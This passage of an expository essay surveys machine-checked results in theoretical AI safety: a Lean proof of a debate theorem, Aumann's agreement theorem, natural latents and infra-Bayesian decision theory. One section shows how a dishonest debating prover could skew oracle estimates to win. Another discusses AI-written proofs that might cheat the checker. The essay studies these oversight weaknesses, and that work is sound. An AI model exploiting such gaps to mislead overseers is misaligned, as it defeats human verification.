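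The proof treats small errors as a change of oracle. An honest A estimates each probability by sampling, and its estimates are almost always close. If B doesn't object, the debate runs M with an oracle that is within 1/d of the true one, so M's chance of ending in yes changes by at most K/d, which is no more than 1/150. A's chance of winning is therefore at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63,

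where one factor of 49/50 allows for bad luck in A's sampling and the other for bad luck in V's.

### The Lean version of the debate

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, released a Lean proof of this theorem with it. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and a fun exercise, and described the paper as "just a baby step". According to the paper, the main purpose was to learn Lean 4.

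Irving built the proof on two small definitions of his own. `Comp` describes a random computation that can query oracles. The oracle is separate from the computation, so Lean can count the queries, and each participant has its own labelled oracle so that their queries are counted separately. `Prob` describes a probability distribution with finitely many possible outcomes. Mathlib has a more general type that allows infinitely many, but a proof that uses it must repeatedly show that averages exist. Irving found this annoying enough to avoid, though he wasn't certain this was the right choice.

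The translation changed some details. The Lean protocol takes its random numbers from outside, so the proof does not cover the exchange in step 2. The constants also differ, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. When Irving posted the statement on Lean's public forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Both numbers are an honest prover's chance of winning, which is why the paper's 2/5 had become 3/5. Irving called that version of the statement "pretty lazy" and replied that the numbers only had to exceed one half.

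The largest omission is the model of computation. According to the code notes in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, on the Lean package index Reservoir, the proof ignores memory and counts only oracle queries as time. Lean has therefore checked who wins and how many queries each participant makes, but not that the provers and the verifier are efficient in the ordinary sense. Checking that would require a formal account of running time, which logical induction also lacks.

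Another choice in the code, about repeated questions, matters more than it seems to. In the 2023 paper, M may ask the same question many times, and the Lipschitz condition covers only oracles that answer yes to a repeated question with the same probability each time. Suppose M asks one question a million times, the true probability of yes is 1/2, and M ends in yes only if the first half-million answers contain at least 500 more yeses than the second. This happens about 16% of the time. Changing the probability for all million answers barely affects the comparison between the halves, so M meets the condition with K = 1.

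But a dishonest A can overstate the probability by 1/600 in the first half and understate it by 1/600 in the second. Under the protocol, B tolerates errors that small. The first half then has about 1,667 more yeses on average, and A wins about 99% of the time, although the theorem's limit is 40%. Irving's code avoids the problem by making each query the whole transcript so far, so that no query recurs. The drifting oracle then counts as a nearby oracle, M needs a K of several hundred, and B has to check A much more closely. The notes mention a different change to the Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger, but not this one.

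Even a complete formalisation would still rest on the theorem's main practical assumptions. Each half of the theorem assumes that one prover is honest, so it gives no protection if both cheat together. It also gives no protection against systematic errors in human judgement, because the oracle defines what counts as correct. The theorem covers only arguments that a person could check by reading them in full, given enough time. Outside that limit, a dishonest prover may quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest prover exponentially long to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a new kind of debate, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies what a verifier can do with only one prover.

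### Why two people cannot agree to disagree

The economist Robert Aumann published the second theorem in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything, and then receive different information. If their updated probabilities for some event, called *posteriors*, are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

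Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The event E happens in states 1 and 4.

If the true state is 1, Ann gives E a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, because Ann's is 1/2 in every state and Bob's is 1/3 in both states that Ann thinks possible. So two people with the same prior can disagree and know that they disagree. But Bob's posterior is not common knowledge, because Bob can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ann couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of E.

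For the proof, let C be the smallest set that contains the true state and is both a union of Ann's groups and a union of Bob's. Whatever is common knowledge is true in every state in C. In the example, C contains all four states.

1. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is p, then it is p in each of her groups inside C. So P(E and G) = p·P(G) for each such group G.
2. Adding these equations over the groups gives P(E and C) = p·P(C), so p = P(E | C).
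3. If Bob's posterior q is also common knowledge, the same argument gives q = P(E | C).
4. Therefore p = q.

Here P(E | C) is 1/2. Bob's posterior is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which also averages to 1/2, so it cannot be 1/3 throughout C.

Ann and Bob would reach agreement if they told each other their probabilities. When Bob announces 1/3, both can rule out state 4. In state 3, Ann would now give E a probability of 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3 as well and moves to 1/2.

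### Counting the assumptions

This short proof uses assumptions that the usual one-sentence statement of the theorem leaves out. It assumes that the groups do not overlap, so Ann never believes anything false and always knows what she knows. It also assumes that each person knows how the other's information divides the states, and that every group used for conditioning has positive probability. The proof uses the common prior only at the end, where P(E | C) has to be the same number for both people.

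Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, reports that the economist Scott Kominers and a group from the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the theorem at an anniversary workshop in Paris. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formalised mathematics, credits the accompanying paper, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, to Chen, Eltschig, Kominers, Ono and Zhang. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "assumption accounting".

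In *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Kominers says that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized". When he asked colleagues about the point that came up in Lean, they found it sensible and assumed that Aumann knew it. Lichtenberg wrongly claims that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem before Axiom did. Aumann's paper contains a proof, and the open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) prints one in an appendix.

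In the comments below his post, Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from the formalisation, since people had known for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, answered that the Lean version reduces this assumption to a single equation,

μ₁(E | C) = μ₂(E | C),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two people's priors. They may differ about everything else. That is a real gain in precision, and steps 2 and 3 above confirm it. But once the posteriors are common knowledge, the left side *is* Ann's posterior and the right side is Bob's, so the reduced assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. The common prior remains useful as a reason to expect the equation to hold.

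People can also track a theorem's hypotheses without Lean. Brandenburger (2026) proves an agreement theorem on paper without assuming a common prior, information groups of this kind, or positive probability. He starts from a family of conditional probabilities, which can be defined even for events of probability zero. Lean's advantage is that authors must state every hypothesis the proof uses and can more easily see what happens when they delete one.

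### What AxiomProver did

AxiomProver is Axiom's AI system for writing Lean proofs. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers usually supply a problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and finds a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. People then write the paper.

The files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* show roughly how people and AxiomProver divided the work on Aumann's theorem. People gave AxiomProver two theorems, the original and a "p-belief" version, in which agents need only believe things with probability at least p instead of knowing them. They cleaned up the formalisation of the original by hand for the paper and left the p-belief version as AxiomProver wrote it. AxiomProver therefore did much of the translation and proof-writing, but people chose the theorems and worked out which assumptions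 were worth reporting.

Aumann's theorem may be easy to reproduce in Lean, since a separate game-theory library on Reservoir also includes it, with its own formal treatment of knowledge. But keeping such proofs usable takes further work. Reservoir lists Irving's *debate* project as depending on version 4.8.0 of Mathlib, while Axiom developed its proof in Lean 4.28.0 and does not promise that it will work in other versions.

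Axiom intends its proof to start EconLib, a public library of economic theory in Lean. Brian Albrecht, an economist unconnected to the company, told Lichtenberg that such a library would be useful, but that the big disputes in antitrust cases "aren't about proving results in a model". Similarly, Lean made the assumptions of these two theorems more precise, but it cannot determine whether two real people share a prior or whether a trained model will argue honestly. Neither project produced a new definition of an agent or a new account of how one should reason. Neither was meant to settle whether its theorem was true, whereas in the work on natural latents the theorem was in doubt.

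## Natural latents: a failed proof replaced by a machine-checked one

Two people can make the same predictions and still divide the world into different concepts. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this worry well known, and it also applies to a person and an AI system. Yet people understand one another, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so some concepts must be easier to share than others. Wentworth and Lorell looked for the concepts that one agent can be sure of finding in any other agent's model of the same data (*Natural Latents*, 2025).

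Much of this work rests on a conjecture whose first published proof, from August 2025, was found to fail two months later. A second proof appeared in August 2026. Lean has checked it, but nobody yet claims to understand it.

### Concepts that survive translation

A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but that is not directly observed. Let X and Y be two observables, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of the same gas. A latent is *natural* if X and Y are independent given the latent (*mediation*), and if X and Y each determine it on their own (*redundancy*). When the gas has reached equilibrium, its temperature meets both conditions. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other.

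Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X and Y, and that each has a latent that mediates between X and Y, meaning that X and Y are independent given that latent. Suppose also that Alice's latent Γ is redundant, meaning that she can compute it from X alone or from Y alone. Then Bob's latent Λ determines Γ. Given Λ, X and Y are independent, so the value of Γ computed from X is independent of the value computed from Y. These two values always agree, which is impossible for independent quantities if either of them varies. So for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Γ.

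The converse also holds. Bob can use X itself as his latent, because X and Y are trivially independent given X. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, Γ must be a function of X, and by the same argument it must also be a function of Y. So the latents guaranteed to translate are exactly the natural ones, provided that Alice and Bob agree on how to split their observations into X and Y. This is a strong assumption for agents like Emmy, who have to divide up the world for themselves.

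### Two measures of redundancy

Few interesting concepts meet these conditions exactly, so the theory needs a way to measure how far a latent falls short. Write H(A | B) for the average number of bits that someone who knows B still lacks about A. Write I(A; B | C) for the number of bits that B adds about A for someone who already knows C. The error in mediation is

I(X; Y | Λ).

There are two ways to measure the errors in redundancy. The *deterministic* errors are

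H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y),

the number of bits of Λ that each observable leaves open. The *stochastic* errors are

I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y),

the number of bits that the second observable would add to the first. Y can't add more than X left open, so the stochastic errors are never larger than the deterministic ones.

Stochastic errors can be much smaller than deterministic ones. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias Λ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and let X and Y be two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch adds only about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first revealed, so each stochastic error is about 0.5 bits. But the bias has infinitely many binary digits, and 1,000 flips settle only the first few, so the deterministic errors are infinite.

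Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to find in data. One looks for three variables, each of which makes the other two nearly independent. They are much worse for translation, though. Alice could attach the results of ten private coin tosses to her latent, and its stochastic errors would not change, because neither X nor Y has any bearing on the tosses. Nothing in Bob's head could tell him how they landed. With the deterministic errors, the translation theorem degrades gently:

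H(Γ | Λ) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y).

The left side is how much of Alice's concept Bob's leaves open. The first term on the right is Bob's error in mediation and the other two are Alice's errors in redundancy. (X reveals all but H(Γ | X) bits of Γ, and Y reveals all but H(Γ | Y). For someone who knows Λ, X and Y share only I(X; Y | Λ) bits, so there is room for little else that both could reveal.)

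Wentworth and Lorell had already written a paper using stochastic latents, and the post introducing *Natural Latents* called it mediocre, with an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. They had kept the weaker, stochastic definition because they feared the stronger, deterministic one would apply to too little of the real world. Their conjecture would remove the need to choose between them. It states that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a fixed factor larger.

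This is easy to see when the errors are exactly zero. The possible values of X and Y must fall into separate blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block. The label of the block is a deterministic natural latent, so we can drop any noise that Alice has added.

The coin example shows why small errors make the problem harder. If the latent is rounded to record only whether the bias is above one half, either batch of flips will usually reveal it. But the latent no longer mediates well, because it doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.55 from one of 0.95, so the first batch still carries a lot of information about the second. Keeping more digits improves mediation but worsens redundancy. A proof has to show that every pair of observables has a workable compromise between the two, including pairs with nothing to round.

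### The proof of August 2025

The deterministic definition dates from 2024, when *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* showed that such a latent is unique up to relabelling and a small error. On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture, but nobody claimed it. On 22 August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a factor of about nine, and closed the bounty. They expected to rely on the result in nearly all their later work.

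The proof had four steps.

1. Replace Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random using only X, with the probabilities P(Λ | X). Y then adds nothing to X about Λ′, so one of the stochastic errors is exactly zero.
2. Improve Λ′ until no error can be made smaller without making another larger.
3. Show that at such an optimum, whenever two values of the latent could both occur with the same value of an observable, they predict exactly the same thing about it. Merging the two values therefore makes no error worse.
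4. Merge all such values. What remains is a deterministic function of the observable.

The first step needed a lemma, published the day before as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It claimed that if both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then the nonzero error of Λ′ is at most 9ε.

All these errors are KL divergences, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. KL divergence is awkward in an argument with several steps, because the divergence from P to R can be far more than the divergence from P to Q plus the divergence from Q to R. Ordinary distance doesn't have this problem, so Wentworth and Lorell replaced the KL divergence with twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the distributions are close. Their argument then had three steps, each covering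 a distance of at most √ε, up to a common factor, so the total distance was at most 3√ε. Squaring this total gives the factor of nine.

To ensure that the distributions were close, they showed the latent only rarely, say one time in a thousand, and showed a blank the rest of the time. This divided every error by a thousand and left the ratios between errors unchanged, so proving the lemma for tiny errors seemed enough.

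### What Gillen and Harwood found

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, mainly to practice this kind of proof. The published proof closed it just before they started, so they decided to work through that proof and improve the nine. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, then spent several days making sure it was real.

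The approximation needs the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and the trick shrinks both probabilities together without changing their ratio. Suppose that two distributions give some outcome probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. After the trick these are 0.0004 and 0.0001. The difference between them is now tiny, but one is still four times the other. The KL divergence is about 0.000255 (in natural units), while the approximation gives

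2 × (√0.0004 − √0.0001)² = 2 × (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0002.

The approximation is too low by about a fifth, and shrinking the probabilities further doesn't help. If the ratio were a million instead of four, the true value would be more than six times the approximation.

The first sign of trouble had been a numerical example in which the error grew by a factor of more than ten. Gillen was convinced this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in his code, until a recalculation with much more precise arithmetic gave the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples before publishing and had also attributed them to rounding.

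By mid-October they accepted that the flaw was real. They soon had a family of examples in which the ratio grew without limit, so no constant could make the lemma true as stated. At one point they thought it more than 80% likely that the problem was fatal to a large part of their theory.

That was too pessimistic, because the translation theorems in *Natural Latents* use the deterministic definition from the start and don't depend on the lemma. No one had found a counterexample to the conjecture either. Gillen looked for one by finding the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent for many distributions. The best deterministic latent was always within a factor of two of the best stochastic one, so the conjecture looked true, although it no longer had a proof.

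### A year of repairs

Wentworth and Lorell tried changing the measure of error. On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a version of the lemma that uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root behaves like a distance, so the argument with several legs works. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the two redundancy errors under this measure, the new latent has one error of zero and the other at most

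(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

A similar bound holds for mediation, and all the errors of the new latent are at most five times the sum of the old ones. But Lorell wasn't sure that this was the right measure, and the result left the original question open. One reader had a language model write a program to look for counterexamples. He reported that it had found none, but said he hadn't read the program.

Harwood and Gillen kept the original measure and collected smaller results. For example, if Γ is any function of X and Y together, its redundancy errors are at most H(Y | X) and H(X | Y). This is because X and Y together determine Γ, so once X is known, the remaining uncertainty about Γ can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about Y, and the same holds with X and Y swapped. They also worked on the case where X and Y are single bits.

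Then Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to use language models on the problem, having them write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean. (A company called Resolution works in roughly this way.) He announced the result on 11 August 2026. There is a number C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many possible values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y)]

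for every latent Λ. Lean had checked this with C = 1771. The same C works however many values X and Y can take, which is what makes the theorem worth having. If C could grow with the size of the problem, a constant Γ that ignores the data altogether would often do.

Lorell declined to write the proof out in ordinary prose, on the grounds that it was too ugly to show to anybody.

### Why the errors are added together

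The 2026 theorem compares totals, but one participant in the discussion that followed wanted a stronger result, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and Γ's redundancy errors are at most some constant times those of Λ. Another participant posted a counterexample that needs only two bits and came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. X and Y then have 0.531 bits of mutual information, and knowing one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The latent Λ reveals X with probability λ = 0.1 and is otherwise blank. X and Y are independent when Λ reveals X and share 0.531 bits when it doesn't, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits. Given Y, X adds information about Λ only when Λ isn't blank, so one redundancy error is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits. The other redundancy error is zero.

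| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ, which reveals X one time in ten | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Whether X and Y differ | 1 | 0.938 | 1.938 |

(The last three latents are functions of X and Y, so their redundancy errors are the deterministic ones.)

Under the strict rule, Γ must have a mediation error of at most 0.478, which excludes the constant. Every other function has a redundancy error of at least 0.469. The four possible pairs can be arranged in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours share the value of one bit. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice on the way round. Each change means that one value of X or of Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Γ. That value comes up half the time, so each change adds half of 0.469 to the redundancy error,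 and two or more changes add at least 0.469.

So the best permitted Γ has ten times the redundancy error of Λ. With λ = 0.01 it would have a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as λ shrinks. The strict version is therefore false, and the participant who proposed it agreed.

Comparing totals avoids the problem. The total for Λ is 0.9 × 0.531 + 0.1 × 0.469, a weighted average of the totals for the constant and for X, so at least one of those two totals must be no higher than Λ's. Here X's total is lower than Λ's. A random latent can use a coin to choose between two functions, which lets it have errors between theirs that neither function has alone. The strict rule excluded the constant, but relaxing the limit on mediation by 0.06 bits would admit it, with no redundancy error.

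The same two bits also show that C can't be 1. Suppose X, Y and a third bit S all agree 85% of the time, and each is the odd one out 5% of the time. X and Y still differ 10% of the time, so the table still applies to them. As a latent, S has three equal errors of 0.090, for a total of 0.271. The best function of X and Y has a total error of 0.469, 1.73 times as large. S is already a single bit, so there is nothing to round off. In 2025, a participant in the original bounty discussion proposed almost exactly this case as a test for any proof that worked by rounding.

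### How large the constant is

Others began reducing 1771 almost at once. Fable, another Anthropic model, got it down to 698. Later contributions brought it to 517, then 96, and more recently below 7. There was also a prediction market on how low it would go by the end of September.

Lorell's numerical experiments repeatedly gave a lower bound of about 1.838, which he took to be roughly the true value. Gillen and Harwood's experiments had given nearly the same number. But such searches can miss worse cases, and another participant soon published a lower bound of 1.948. Lower bounds have since passed 2.

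Some of these figures are better established than others. The 1771 and the 698 are both Lean theorems. Claude rebuilt the 698 version from a clean copy and found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. It also found that the main theorems, which others would import, still used 1771. The 96 was contributed to the same Lean repository. The 1.838 was only ever a numerical estimate. Anyone can check the counterexample to the strict version by hand, as above. It seems wise to treat the newest bounds, below 7 and above 2, as provisional until someone independent has rebuilt them.

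The size of the constant C matters a lot in practice. For the coin with two batches of 1,000 flips, the stochastic errors of the bias total about 1 bit, so the theorem with C = 1771 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 1,771 bits. But the two batches have only about 3.9 bits of mutual information, so a constant latent, which carries no information about the coin, already has a total error of about 3.9 bits. A constant latent would meet even the bound for C = 7. If the true value of C is close to 2, the theorem would guarantee a latent with a total error of about 2 bits, which would have to carry some information about the coin. With C = 1771, the theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors total less than 1/1771 of the mutual information between X and Y.

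### Checking a proof that nobody has read

A reader of the announcement worried that the AI systems might have proved something other than what Lorell meant. Some people had other AI systems review the files. Others wondered whether a model that reads another model's cheating might accept it.

Before the announcement, one participant had written the conjecture in Lean without AI help. With a little extra code to connect the two versions, Lorell's files proved this statement as well. The participant then ran the result through Comparator, a tool that guards against proofs written to fool the ordinary check. He could therefore accept the theorem without trusting anything an AI system had written, because the kernel had checked the proof and a person had written the statement.

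The version for more than two observables shows how easily one can prove a different statement from the one intended. A participant working mainly with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number. He had read the definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that his theorem was about *weak* natural latents, which can be recovered from the remaining observables when any one is left out. He had meant *strong* natural latents, which can be recovered from any single observable. The two definitions are the same for two observables, since leaving one out leaves just one. He has since added Lean proofs for the strong case and for everything in between.

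Several people had tried to do what Lorell did and failed. One gave the bounty problem to Google's Gemini in 2025 and got no proof. Another spent about two weeks in 2026 prompting Fable while he did other work. Fable produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant, but it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times and he didn't trust it. He asked for a Lean version and gave up after a week of estimates that only a couple more sessions were needed. He may well have had a correct proof, or most of one, but he couldn't tell without a finished Lean file.

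The work has not produced an explanation. Somebody asked Lorell why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, and whether some missing theory would make the proof short or the conjecture was slightly unnatural. He had no idea, and he hadn't gone through the inside of the proof with much care, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of doing it in Lean. He wants a simpler proof, and one that shows how to construct Γ. The failed 2025 proof at least contained ideas that readers could discuss and try to reuse.

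A smaller constant may also help with this. Lorell expects that a proof with a constant close to the true one would have to follow the real structure of the problem, while a proof that only gets to 500 can use steps that explain nothing. The man who gave up on Fable has promised to spend as long as it takes to understand the proof once somebody gets the constant small. Another participant, who had used many tokens on the problem, said it had been fun but doubted that it was especially important for the wider work on natural concepts.

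## Infra-Bayesian beliefs: acting well when no hypothesis is true

The theorem about translating concepts assumes two agents who already predict the data equally well, but an agent much smaller than its world may have no hypothesis that predicts the data correctly. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's account of how such an agent should form beliefs and act. In it, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, worked out the details together and published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020. They now send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* because their own notation is obsolete.

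### Losing money with false hypotheses

In the first section, an agent with two false hypotheses watched a fair coin, and its only failure was to predict badly. Gelb's opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that also loses money, with no limit on how much.

Bob is a Bayesian, and Omega is a very good predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of true answers are equally likely. In each round Omega chooses which question to ask. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

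Bob assumes that his answer has no influence on the facts. Whichever question he hears, one of the two answers must then have a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on it seems to be worth at least

1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.05.

He therefore bets every time. But Omega knows the true answers and also knows what Bob would say to each question. Bob would be right about both questions only one time in four. The other three times, Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. His real average per round is

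1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475,

or a loss of about $47.50 over a hundred rounds. More experience doesn't help, because whatever Bob has learned, one answer still looks at least as likely as the other. He could escape by believing that his answers change the facts, but that would be a very odd belief about the world.

Gelb quotes Kosoy's diagnosis that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They have to be able to compute their hypotheses, and Omega is too complicated for that. One reader objected that a learner can sometimes tell apart two hypotheses that it can't compute. For example, an unknown function might take a network and return either the size of the largest group of mutually joined points or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner who may choose the network can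 ask about one in which all n points are joined to one another, where the first answer is n and the second is 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a feasibly learnable set of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the universe.

### Sets of probabilities

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and has no view about which values in that range are more likely. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent's belief is the credal set of all distributions that give heads a probability in that range. Such a set is *closed*, which here means it includes its end points, so there is always a worst distribution. It is also *convex*, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Adding mixtures never changes the worst case, because the expected payoff under a mixture lies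 between the expected payoffs under the distributions being mixed.

The agent values a bet at its lowest expected payoff over the set. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The agent would rather have 0.45 for certain than either bet. No single probability p of heads could justify these preferences, because p and 1 − p would both have to be below 0.45, and they sum to 1.

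An agent with a private fair coin could do better by tossing it to choose between the two bets. It would win half the time whatever the chance of heads, and 0.5 is more than 0.45. But Appel and Kosoy don't assume that agents have such a coin. They treat any source of randomness as part of the environment, where it may be biased or somebody may be able to read it.

A credal set can also describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit is 0 is the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences that assign it probability 1. An agent can use this hypothesis even if the other bits are too hard to predict. A version of logical induction could already learn from such partial hypotheses, but it only made predictions. Infra-Bayesian agents also use them to choose actions.

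The hypothesis of Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian character, is a set of distributions. It contains every distribution Bob might have held, and so covers every way Omega might choose its questions. Whatever answers she decides on, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks her a question she'll get wrong whenever such a question exists. Betting is worth −$0.475 under that distribution, while refusing is worth $0 under all of them, so she refuses.

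An agent can have many hypotheses like this, with an ordinary prior probability for each. It chooses a *policy*, a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. To evaluate a policy, it finds the worst expected reward under each hypothesis and averages these using the prior. Appel and Kosoy see their contribution as combining sets of probabilities, which were not new, with the theory of reinforcement learning.

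### Keeping to a plan

Appel and Kosoy use a fair coin to show what goes wrong when an agent learns from an observation by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no idea which.

In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". (The original example had 0 instead of 0.1, which produces a tie. A reader suggested the change.)

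| Plan | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The other two plans have worst cases of 0.3 and 0, so before the toss the agent should plan to say "tails" whatever happens.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule favors neither. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.1. Saying "tails" would earn 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore says "heads" and breaks its plan, although it always knew the coin might land this way.

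The calculation has lost track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, that possibility contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse. Appel and Kosoy keep this information by replacing each distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m is a *measure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number. To update on an event, the agent keeps the part of m where the event happens, without dividing by the event's probability. It adds to b the expected reward from the part it has removed. The value of an action is then b plus the reward weighted by m:

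- "tails": 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in Copy, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in Reverse
- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in Copy, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 in Reverse

The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.3, as they were before the toss, so the agent says "tails". This agreement between earlier and later choices is called *dynamic consistency*.

Both parts of the pair are necessary. Suppose one distribution assigned the observation a probability of 0.5 and another assigned it 0.01. Applying Bayes' rule to each separately would discard this fifty-fold difference, while leaving m undivided preserves it. But leaving m undivided would make things worse without b, because the second distribution's rewards would all shrink to almost nothing and it would nearly always be the worst case. Its b adds back the reward expected under that distribution in the cases where the observation didn't occur.

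An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of such pairs that meets some further conditions. A credal set is the simple case where each m is a probability distribution and each b is zero. After an update, the agent rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change how it ranks actions.

Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done if things had gone differently. The reader who suggested 0.1 asked why an agent that has seen heads should still care about that. The person who replied said one could equally ask why a Bayesian's beliefs should be tied to earlier ones. Guarantees about learning are also stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. This is a good reason for the algorithm's designer, but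 it is less convincing for an agent that has come to distrust its earlier judgment. The person who replied accepted that such an agent might need a different rule.

### Predictors and boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The contents of the large box depend on the agent's policy, so the problem doesn't fit the usual definition of an environment, which responds only to the agent's actions.

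Appel and Kosoy represent the problem as a set of two ordinary environments, one for each prediction. They add a rule that gives the agent an infinite reward, called *Nirvana*, if it proves the prediction wrong.

| Choice | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nirvana is never the worst case, so the worst case for each choice is an environment where the prediction is right. The agent therefore takes only the large box. Without the rule, the two Nirvana entries would be $0 and $1,001,000. The worst case would then be $0 for taking only the large box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

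This version of the rule requires an agent that doesn't randomise. If the agent chose by tossing a coin, either prediction would be wrong half the time, so the expected reward would be infinite under both. One of the two authors later wrote that the rule began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but follows naturally from the most elegant way of setting up the mathematics.

The problem is harder if the large box is transparent. Suppose the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave the small box behind. Even if the agent would do so, the environments include one where the predictor expects it to take both boxes and so leaves the large box empty. There the agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is therefore the $1,000 in the small box, no better than for an agent that would always take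 both.

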